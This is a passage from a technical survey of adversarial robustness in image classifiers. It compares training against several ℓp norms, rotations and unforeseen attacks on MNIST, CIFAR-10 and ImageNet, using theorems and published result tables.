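Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network whose accuracy fell to 35% and 0% had "performed exactly as intended", because a boundary that is robust under ℓ∞ can be quite different from the most robust boundary under ℓ2. They added that the new models have the same weakness: the accuracy of ABS falls from 80% under ℓ2 to 8% under ℓ∞, and that of Binary ABS falls from 77% under ℓ∞ to 39% under ℓ2.

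In the usual sense, a model overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind. The network did not overfit in this sense, since it kept 88% accuracy on test images under the attack it was built to resist. But robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes only up to 0.3, a fifth of the radius that Schott and colleagues used. This limit explains why accuracy could fall under ℓ2 attacks, without any theorem about spheres.

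Schott and colleagues also argued that the network had not learned better features, and their table supports this. Rounding pixels to black or white gives 64% accuracy under ℓ∞, because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1 and a change of 0.3 cannot push them past the midpoint. Under ℓ2, rounding gives no benefit. Tramèr and Boneh found similar thresholding in the first layer of Mądry and colleagues' network, which contains filters that respond only once a pixel passes about 0.3 or 0.7. The network met its training objective, but on MNIST a model can do that without learning much about the shapes of digits.

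The ICLR 2019 abstract of *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* no longer uses the word "overfits". It instead describes the network as less robust than undefended networks to ℓ0 perturbations and still highly susceptible to ℓ2 perturbations.

*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) raises the complaint again. It reports that ℓ2 changes of size √d·8/255 easily fool a classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and describes the two kinds of perturbation as only slightly different. But for a CIFAR-10 image, that ℓ2 radius is 1.74, more than three times the usual 0.5. The ℓ2 set contains the entire ℓ∞ set as well as much larger changes to a few pixels, so the classifier's failure is not surprising.

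### When two norms do not conflict

Two norms cannot conflict if one perturbation set contains the other. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that robustness to both then reduces to robustness in a single norm.

Robustness to two perturbation sets can imply robustness to a third. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) proves that guarantees for both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ imply a guarantee for every norm in between. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that withstands ℓ1 changes of 12 and ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 must also withstand ℓ2 changes of about 0.22. For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 figure is about 0.6, because it must also withstand every weighted average of an allowed ℓ1 change and an allowed ℓ∞ change.

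The conflict in Theorem 1 disappears if either radius is small enough. If the ℓ1 radius is just below 1 instead of 2, the adversary cannot change the sign of x0, and a classifier that uses only this sign is right 95% of the time under both attacks. If the ℓ∞ radius is 0.015 instead of 0.06, the sign of the sum is right 93% of the time under both. Tramèr and Boneh chose radii at which each attack can completely reverse one of the two sources of information.

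Real images may also be less prone to conflict than this distribution. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Apart from a few very noisy examples, the distance between classes is three to seven times the usual attack radius, so there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images.

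The gap between real classes is encouraging but does not rule out a conflict, because such a gap would also appear in samples from the distribution in Theorem 1. With 10,000 noisy coordinates, even the closest pair of opposite-class inputs among tens of thousands would differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, over 60 times the radius of 0.06. A classifier could be robust on all the sampled inputs and still, averaged over the two attacks, do no better than guessing on new ones. We also can't tell from ℓ∞ measurements whether an ℓ∞ change to one image and an ℓ1 change to another could produce the same picture.

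A recent theorem suggests that perturbation types conflict little at small radii. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs. For an adversary limited to size ε in any norm, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough in a sense that depends on the norm. The most robust boundaries for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 therefore approach each other as both radii shrink, because both approach the Bayes boundary.

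The theorem requires a continuous density of data everywhere in the input space, and the difference between the two classes' densities must grow steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary. Neither earlier example meets these conditions. In Theorem 1, x0 takes only two values. The concentric spheres have no data between them, and many different boundaries in that gap are equally accurate. Morris and colleagues also allow classifiers of any complexity. Their guarantee for finite data requires more than ε^(−1.5d) samples, up to a constant factor. With 784 coordinates and a radius of 0.1, that number has over a thousand digits.

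For linear classifiers, the change from small to large radii appears gradual. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) examines which penalty on a classifier's weights gives the lowest error under attack. With no attack, the ℓ2 norm is best for the data the paper considers. As the radius grows, the best norm moves smoothly towards ℓ1, the dual of ℓ∞, and at intermediate radii a norm between ℓ2 and ℓ1 does better than either.

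The training algorithm may also explain why a network is robust in one norm and fragile in another. Many classifiers can fit the same data, and algorithms differ in which ones they tend to find. This tendency is called implicit bias. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) shows that robustness suffers when an algorithm's implicit bias does not suit the threat model. In its experiments with linear models and image classifiers, the choice of algorithm matters more as the perturbation radius grows. Poor robustness in a second norm therefore does not prove that the data require different features.

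*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) gives a way to measure the conflict in a particular classifier by splitting the union error, the share of inputs on which at least one of two attacks succeeds, into two parts. The first is the higher of the two single-norm error rates, and the second is the "alignment error", the share of inputs that only the other attack can break. If one attack succeeds on 30% of inputs and the other on 20%, the union error is 30% when the second group lies entirely inside the first and 50% when the groups do not overlap. In Theorem 1, the two single-norm error rates always add up to at least 100%, so the union error is at least 50% even when the groups overlap completely.

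## Training against several norms at once

Theorem 1 rules out robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for one artificial distribution at certain radii. Researchers test whether photographs pose the same problem by training one network against several norms and comparing it with networks trained against a single norm each.

### Max, avg and union accuracy

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several perturbation sets in two ways. Both methods run a separate attack for each set on every training image, so the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of sets.

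- The "max" strategy trains only on the altered image with the highest loss.
- The "avg" strategy trains on all the altered images and averages their losses.

The max strategy matches an adversary who can choose the most damaging perturbation type for each image. Union accuracy measures robustness to this adversary as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every type of attack. The avg strategy can reduce robustness in one norm in exchange for a larger gain in another, even if union accuracy falls.

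A network's union accuracy cannot exceed its robust accuracy in its weakest norm. Tramèr and Boneh therefore took the best single-norm network for each norm and used the lowest of their scores as an estimate of the best possible union accuracy. A network could reach that figure only if it matched the best single-norm network in the hardest norm and every image that survived the attack in that norm also survived the others. Better single-norm networks would raise the estimate.

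The experiments also needed a better ℓ1 attack. PGD's steepest step in ℓ1 changes a single pixel value, so the attack progresses slowly. Tramèr and Boneh's version changes many of the most influential values at each step.

### A five-point gap on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.84, in ℓ1.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ1 7.84 | Union |
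|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The best possible union accuracy was 66.2%, which is the accuracy of the network trained only against ℓ1 attacks when tested on those attacks. The max strategy reached 61.1%. An adversary who could combine ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on the same image lowered the max network's accuracy to 58.0%.

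Training on ℓ∞ gave little robustness to ℓ1, but the network trained on ℓ1 kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The inequalities between norms do not explain this accuracy, because robustness to ℓ1 changes of up to 7.84 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255. In Theorem 1, a classifier that relies on the ℓ1-robust feature fails almost completely under ℓ∞, but many of the features that the ℓ1 network uses on photographs are also robust in ℓ∞ at these radii.

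### Gradient masking on MNIST

The results were worse on MNIST, although its handwritten digits are much easier to classify than photographs. Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. Models trained against only one of these norms reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy against attacks in that norm, so the ceiling for union accuracy was 71.8%. The max strategy reached 52.4% and the avg strategy 49.9%.

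Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, in which a network's loss is so flat around an image that gradient-based attacks have no useful direction to follow, even though damaging perturbations exist nearby. The ℓ∞ specialist, for example, kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD in ℓ2 but only 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels.

The cause is threshold filters like those in Mądry and colleagues' network, which output zero until a pixel value passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ adversary cannot raise them past that point. An ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 10 can activate the filters by turning ten black pixels white, and an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 2 can do so by turning four white. But a small change to a black pixel does not affect the filters' output, so the gradient gives PGD almost no information about which pixels to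 change.

The max and avg networks also learned thresholds. Their ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks relied on gradients, so masking those gradients lowered the training loss without making the networks robust. The ℓ2 specialist did not learn thresholds, apparently by luck. It scored 74.7% against ℓ2 PGD, less than the ℓ∞ specialist's 78.1%, so thresholds would have served its training objective better. But it was far more robust against other ℓ2 attacks.

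### One attack that switches between norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, changed the attack used in training. The max strategy runs each attack to the end and then picks a winner. Their method, multi steepest descent, chooses again at every step:

1. From the current perturbation, take one step in the steepest direction for each norm.
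2. Move each result back into the permitted set for its norm, if it has left it.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and repeat.

On MNIST, with the same radii as Tramèr and Boneh, this method raised union accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for Maini and colleagues' own max network and 34.9% for their avg network. The new network had fewer threshold filters and was more robust to gradient-free attacks. The method was also easier to tune. About 40% of the settings tried gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the max settings gave more than 40%.

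On CIFAR-10 they trained a smaller network than Tramèr and Boneh's, against three norms and with larger radii.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
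| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The multi-norm network beat the specialists in ℓ2 and ℓ1, and scored only 2.7 points below the ℓ∞ specialist in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 specialist had failed to become robust, scoring 69.1% against the PGD attack it trained on but 8.4% against an attack that does not use gradients. Training against other norms as well gave much better ℓ1 robustness than training against ℓ1 alone, so a specialist's score can depend more on how it was trained than on the data.

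Maini and colleagues also compared their method with Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results at the original radii, and reported 63.2% for their method and 61.1% for the earlier one. That difference is too small to rely on, because Maini and colleagues ran each attack from a single starting point, while Tramèr and Boneh restarted their gradient attacks 20 times. On MNIST, ten restarts and a wider set of attacks lowered one network's score from 65.2% to 58.4%.

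### Why RAMP concentrates on ℓ1 and ℓ∞

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) observe that an ℓ∞-trained network loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness after one epoch of training with ℓ1 attacks. They add two things to the max strategy.

The first addition, logit pairing, is a penalty. For each training image, the method runs an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack. If the network still classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, the penalty pushes the network's class probabilities for the ℓ1 version towards those for the ℓ∞ version. The second addition, gradient projection, is meant to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. It runs one round of ordinary training and one of adversarial training from the same weights, then compares the resulting weight changes layer by layer. Where the two changes point in broadly the same direction, it adds part of the ordinary change to the adversarial one.

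Jiang and Singh treat ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as the main conflict at the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. They say that these two sets of permitted perturbations have the largest volumes and so give an attacker the most room to search. However, the ℓ2 set is larger than the ℓ1 set. In 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 sets have the same volumes as cubes with sides of about 0.063, 0.037 and 0.021 respectively. Judged by volume alone, the main conflict would be between ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

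A network trained against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also gains ℓ2 robustness if it is roughly linear near the image. This is because weighted averages of the allowed ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes include every ℓ2 change up to a size of about 0.6, which is more than the allowed ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

The pair of norms that conflicts most depends on the radii. If the ℓ∞ radius is 2/255, those weighted averages cover ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.3, and Jiang and Singh identify ℓ1 and ℓ2 as the main conflicting pair. If the ℓ2 radius is 1.5 instead of 0.5, they identify ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

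RAMP gave its best results when Jiang and Singh used it to fine-tune large networks already trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Union accuracy reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, where the radii were 255 in ℓ1, 2 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞. On the same two networks, E-AT, which needs less computation and picks an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack at random, reached 51.6% and 23.4%.

The advantage nearly disappears when training starts from scratch. With ResNet-18, a small network, RAMP reached 44.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for max, 43.9% for multi steepest descent and 40.1% for avg. Scores varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so the top three are indistinguishable. The 12-point lead of multi steepest descent over max in Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table does not appear here either, which suggests that their max network was poorly tuned. A network with the same architecture trained only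 against ℓ∞ attacks scored 47.4% on those attacks, which puts RAMP about 3 points below the ceiling.

### Later tests in four norms

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 published robust networks in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, using 1,000 images for each. They report robust accuracy separately for each norm, and a network's lowest figure is an upper limit on its union accuracy. Four of their CIFAR-10 networks show how much the training norm and other factors matter.

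| Norm used in training | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The last network comes from Maini and colleagues. Its ℓ∞ accuracy of 36.0% is well below the 42.5% to 48.0% that they measured for their three multi-norm networks, and the slightly larger radius (0.031 instead of 0.03) is unlikely to account for all of the difference. The ℓ2-trained network is more robust than it in all three norms, although it was not trained on ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks. A network trained against every norm can therefore be less robust in each of them than a good network trained against one. The comparison does not show that ℓ2 training is better, because these networks differ in more than their training norm.

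Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations only. Two of them have almost the same robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255 (45.3% and 46.1%), but score 8.1% and 36.1% against ℓ1 perturbations of radius 40. Training against ℓ∞ therefore does not determine a network's robustness in other norms, and some ℓ∞-robust networks rely on features that also survive ℓ1 perturbations.

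*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that across ten CIFAR-10 networks trained only against ℓ∞, accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than in ℓ∞. This figure is hard to interpret because Talluri lists several radii for each norm without saying which ones produced the drop, and used only one ℓ1 attack. At the fixed radii in the table above, the ℓ∞-trained network drops by 57 points in ℓ1. None of Talluri's ten networks was trained against several norms, so the result doesn't show how well such training works.

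### Norms and spurious features

The norm also affects whether a network relies on the object in a picture or on its surroundings. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of inputs. The core features determine the answer. The spurious features are only correlated with the core ones, as a watery background is with a duck. They proved that the model's average squared error under attack is

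σ² + 1.6·ε·σ·‖θ‖∗ + ε²·‖θ‖∗²

where θ is the list of weights, ‖θ‖∗ its dual norm, ε the radius and σ the model's typical error on unaltered data. Adversarial training therefore accepts a larger ordinary error if that makes the dual norm small enough.

Suppose a spurious input is almost a copy of a core input. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core input, or a weight of ½ on each. Splitting the weight lowers the dual norm from 1 to 0.5 against an ℓ1 adversary and to 0.71 against an ℓ2 adversary, so adversarial training in those norms encourages the model to use the spurious input. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the dual norm stays at 1, so splitting the weight doesn't help. But if the spurious input varies on twice the scale of the core input, a weight of ½ on the spurious input alone gives the same prediction with a dual norm of 0.5. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations,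 where ℓ1 and ℓ2 training increased reliance on spurious features, but ℓ∞ training did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

They then tested 20 ImageNet networks, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. In one test, they replaced each image's background with one from the same class or a random class, and measured how much lower accuracy was with the random background. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ℓ2 networks and five of the ℓ∞ networks. A second test showed land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Mismatches hurt performance more than in ordinary networks for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks. They tested no ℓ1-trained networks, so only the linear model supports the claim about ℓ1.

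In a further experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green according to class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the network did under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A feature can therefore be robust even if it is unrelated to the object. Training under any of the three norms favours spurious features with a large scale, so multi-norm training may favour some features that nobody would want a classifier to use.

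### Missing features or failed training

The remaining gap of 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 may exist because some photographs contain no features that are robust in every norm, or because such features exist and training fails to find them.

Most images must have shared features. Tramèr and Boneh's max network classified 62.5% of test images correctly under ℓ1 attacks and 61.1% under both types, so it classified only 1.4% correctly under ℓ1 but not ℓ∞ attacks. They concluded that most images are robust to both attacks or to neither, and suggested that some are easier to classify robustly. The disagreement is about the few images that a network trained against one attack classifies correctly and a multi-norm network does not.

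Their CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% training accuracy with both strategies. Tramèr and Boneh inferred that training against several norms widens the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. They tentatively suggested that the networks memorise more because no features that resist both attacks can be found during training. The 100% accuracy makes it unlikely that the networks were too small or that the training procedure could not reduce the training loss. It does not establish whether features that resist both attacks exist. A large enough network could memorise samples from the distribution in Theorem 1, where no classifier does better than guessing on new inputs, or photographs whose shared features take more than 50,000 examples to learn.

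There is more direct evidence that training at least sometimes fails. On MNIST, multi steepest descent scored 16 points higher than max with the same digits, architecture and radii, so the data cannot explain the max network's lower score. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a CIFAR-10 network with the avg strategy against ℓ∞ noise and small rotations. Rotating an image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a classifier could check for those pixels and pass the image to the appropriate specialist. By their figures, this would give an average robust accuracy of about 77%, but the network they trained reached only 73.0%.

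The evidence for a real conflict comes mainly from CIFAR-10, where max, multi steepest descent and RAMP all reach about 44% with the same small network, though they choose or use the attacks differently. A limit in the images would explain this, but so would a shortage of data, since all three networks learned from the same limited set of photographs.

More data would help to tell the two apart. If shared features are merely hard to learn, the gap between multi-norm networks and specialists should shrink as the training set grows, whereas in Theorem 1 no amount of data would close it. RAMP's results with extra data do not settle this. Networks trained on additional images and then fine-tuned reached union accuracies of 52.7% to 53.3%, about 10 points more than a ResNet-50 trained without those images, but their architectures also differed. The specialists improve with extra data as well.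 According to Talluri's list of leaderboard results, the largest of these networks scored 65.87% in ℓ∞ before fine-tuning; it scored 54.7% afterwards. That 11-point loss does not show how much a network of the same size would lose if it trained against all three norms from the start.

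## Rotations, colour changes and attacks nobody trained for

The perturbation sets considered so far limit how much an adversary may change pixel values. A slight tilt of the camera changes many pixel values completely, even though the object stays the same. The definition of a robust feature also covers such changes, because Δ may be any set of altered inputs, such as all rotations of a photograph by up to 30 degrees.

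### Why a small rotation is a large ℓp change

Take a black image of 28 by 28 pixels with a white vertical bar in the middle, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, roughly like a handwritten 1. Rotating the image by an angle θ about its centre moves the point (u, v) to

(u·cos θ − v·sin θ, u·sin θ + v·cos θ).

At 15 degrees, the top of the bar moves from (0, 10) to about (−2.6, 9.7). Since the bar is only two pixels wide, its top now covers pixels that used to be black, and the pixels it used to cover turn black. If each pixel's brightness is the share of it that the bar covers, the changes have these sizes:

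| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 15 degrees | 49 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Shift sideways by 2 pixels | 80 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Erase the bar | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Radius that Tramèr and Boneh allowed on MNIST | 10 | 2 | 0.3 |

The rotation exceeds each radius by a factor of three to five. Larger radii would not help, because in any of these norms, a radius large enough to allow the rotation would also allow the adversary to erase the bar.

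### Networks under rotation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested image classifiers against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. They tried 775 combinations per image (31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts) and counted an image as correctly classified only if the network classified every version correctly.

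| Network | Unaltered images | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much less accurate under rotations and shifts, mostly because of the shifts. With shifts alone, accuracy was 34.1% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 89.8% for the ordinary one. With rotations alone, the two were about equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training made little difference.

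Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because part of the picture was missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and trained new networks on the padded images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Gradient-based attacks work poorly for rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and shift reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts reduced it to 20.1%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle changes, and the gradient method gets stuck on them.

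Training on rotated and shifted images does improve robustness to them. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, it kept 69.2% accuracy against the full search. Training on a wider range of rotations and shifts and taking a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image raised this to 81.5%. CIFAR-10 photographs therefore contain many features that survive rotation, although networks mostly fail to learn them under ordinary or ℓ∞ training.

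### A feature that the adversary can move

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to noise and robustness to movement can conflict, much as they can for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. For their Theorem 2, they arrange the coordinates of the earlier distribution in a grid, like pixels, and assume that a small rotation or shift can move x0 to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. The weak coordinates all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no statistical difference. In this version x0 also varies a little, following a normal distribution with mean y.

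The values below give the usefulness of two features when there are 200 weak coordinates, η = 0.14 and x0 has a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum covers only the 152 weak coordinates at positions that x0 cannot reach.

| Feature | No attack | ℓ∞ noise of 0.28 | Movement among 49 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.89 | 0.64 | about −1.9 |
| Sum of 152 weak coordinates | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 |

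The feature x0 depends on a known position. Noise barely affects it, but a shift puts a weak coordinate in that position. The adversary can choose the shift that puts the most misleading value there. The sum does not depend on exact positions, so shifts do not affect it, but noise can reverse it.

Theorem 2 extends this from features to all classifiers. A classifier's error rate, averaged over ℓ∞ noise of 2η and movement, is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N. At the settings above, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under noise and another can do so under movement, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

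The proof follows the plan of Theorem 1. Noise makes the weak coordinates look like those of the other class, and movement has to do the same for x0. The adversary hides x0 among the N positions, where random variation almost masks it, and moves a weak value that could pass for the other class's x0 into its place. The bound is slightly below one half because the hidden x0 is still faintly detectable.

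The theorem depends on the reliable feature being a single pixel that disappears among its neighbours once it moves. In a photograph, the parts of an object move together, so a network can still recognise the object in its new place. The conflict should therefore be milder for real images.

### Training on noise and rotations together

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 and the rotations and shifts used by Engstrom and colleagues. The network trained only on noise had a union accuracy of 8.7%, and the network trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% under noise. The max strategy gave a union accuracy of 65.7%, about 5 points below the ceiling of 71.0%. On MNIST, with noise of 0.3, the same strategy reached 83.8%, compared with a ceiling of 91.4%. These gaps show a conflict between the two kinds of robustness, though a far smaller one than in Theorem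 2.

Union accuracy assumes that the adversary uses one kind of attack per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a mixed attack, which can use a share β of the rotation and shift limits together with a share 1 − β of the noise radius.

An adversary gains nothing by mixing two kinds of ℓp noise against a linear classifier, or against a network that is approximately linear over the whole range of allowed changes, because the damage from each kind is proportional to its budget.

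The damage from movement is not proportional to the budget used. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.1 and noise alone can reduce that lead by 1. Suppose moving x0 does the most damage when it swaps places with its neighbour, which also reduces the lead by 1 but uses only 2/49 of the movement budget. Neither attack alone changes the classification. A mixed attack can make the swap and still use 47/49 of the noise budget, which reduces the lead by 1.96 and changes the classification.

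Real networks showed the same pattern. Mixing noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, while mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3 points. Testing attacks separately can therefore overstate how robust a network is, even if the adversary only combines attacks that were tested.

### Random rotations and forgetting

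In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy on images rotated by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction, and separately under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The table shows their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotated images | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
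| ℓ∞ attacks | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, then rotated images | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotated images, then ℓ∞ attacks | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| ℓ∞ attacks on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Rotated images, then gradual training on both | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Retraining for one kind of robustness erased the other almost completely. Training on both at once kept some of each but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Accuracy still fell, but by less, with the gradual method, which increases the rotation range and the noise radius in steps.

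Kamath and colleagues also report that networks become steadily less consistent at classifying rotated images as the ℓ∞ training radius grows. The accuracies in the table show little sign of this, since ℓ∞ training alone lowered accuracy on rotated images by less than one point. The drop in accuracy is clear when one network has to learn robustness to both rotations and ℓ∞ perturbations.

They support the experiments with a theorem, but it proves less than they conclude from it. In their distribution, rotations rearrange the weak coordinates around a fixed central coordinate, x0, which matches the label with probability p. If p is 0.6, a classifier that is right on 97% of randomly rotated inputs can be right on at most 35% under ℓ∞ attack. But a classifier that uses only the sign of x0 is right with probability p under both kinds of change, so if p is 0.95, it is right 95% of the time under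 both. The theorem therefore rules out good combined robustness only when the central feature is unreliable.

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) give a simpler reason for the conflict. They consider circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. A linear classifier that ignores such shifts has to give every position the same weight, so it can use only the average pixel value. Equal weights are the worst arrangement against ℓ∞ noise, which can push every pixel in the same direction.

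### Attacks left out of training

A defender may not know which changes an adversary will use. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore tested ImageNet classifiers with six attacks meant to be kept out of training. One attack warps the image smoothly, one changes the frequency values that JPEG compression stores, and the other four add ℓ1 noise, fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The adversary optimises each effect to fool the network, for example by choosing the shape of the fog.

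For each attack, Kang and colleagues scored a network by its accuracy over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy of networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means the network matches that best accuracy.

| Training | ℓ∞ score | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
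| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, 18.8 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training helped against attacks the networks had never seen. Many features that survive ℓ∞ or ℓ2 noise therefore also survive other changes. Raising the ℓ∞ radius from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average for the other attacks by 5. Some of the features the network stopped using at the larger radius had probably helped against the other attacks. Adding ℓ∞ to ℓ2 training doubled the computation and gained only 0.2 points.

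*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison on CIFAR-10, testing 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included ℓp noise, smooth warping and recolouring, which shifts the colours of pixels. Each network's score on an attack was relative to a small network trained on that attack. The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise with extra data. When each network was judged only on its worst attack, the best score was 3.30, for one trained with a perceptual distance.

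The 3.30 is the defended network's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's. If the specialist classified 60% of images correctly under that attack, the defended network would have classified about 2% correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The figure is the minimum over 180 attacks, including very strong ones, so it is a poor guide to typical performance. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest. No network scored above 38.48 on average against elastic warping, even though most did reasonably well against noise.

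When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to the training set of a small network, the network's average score rose to 69.14, but its worst-case score barely changed.

### When nobody can list the attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a known perturbation set carries over to a larger, unknown one. Their answer uses the "variation" of a network's learned features, which is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. If the final layer and the loss respond smoothly to the features, the increase in loss from the known set to the unknown one is at most a constant times the variation across the unknown set.

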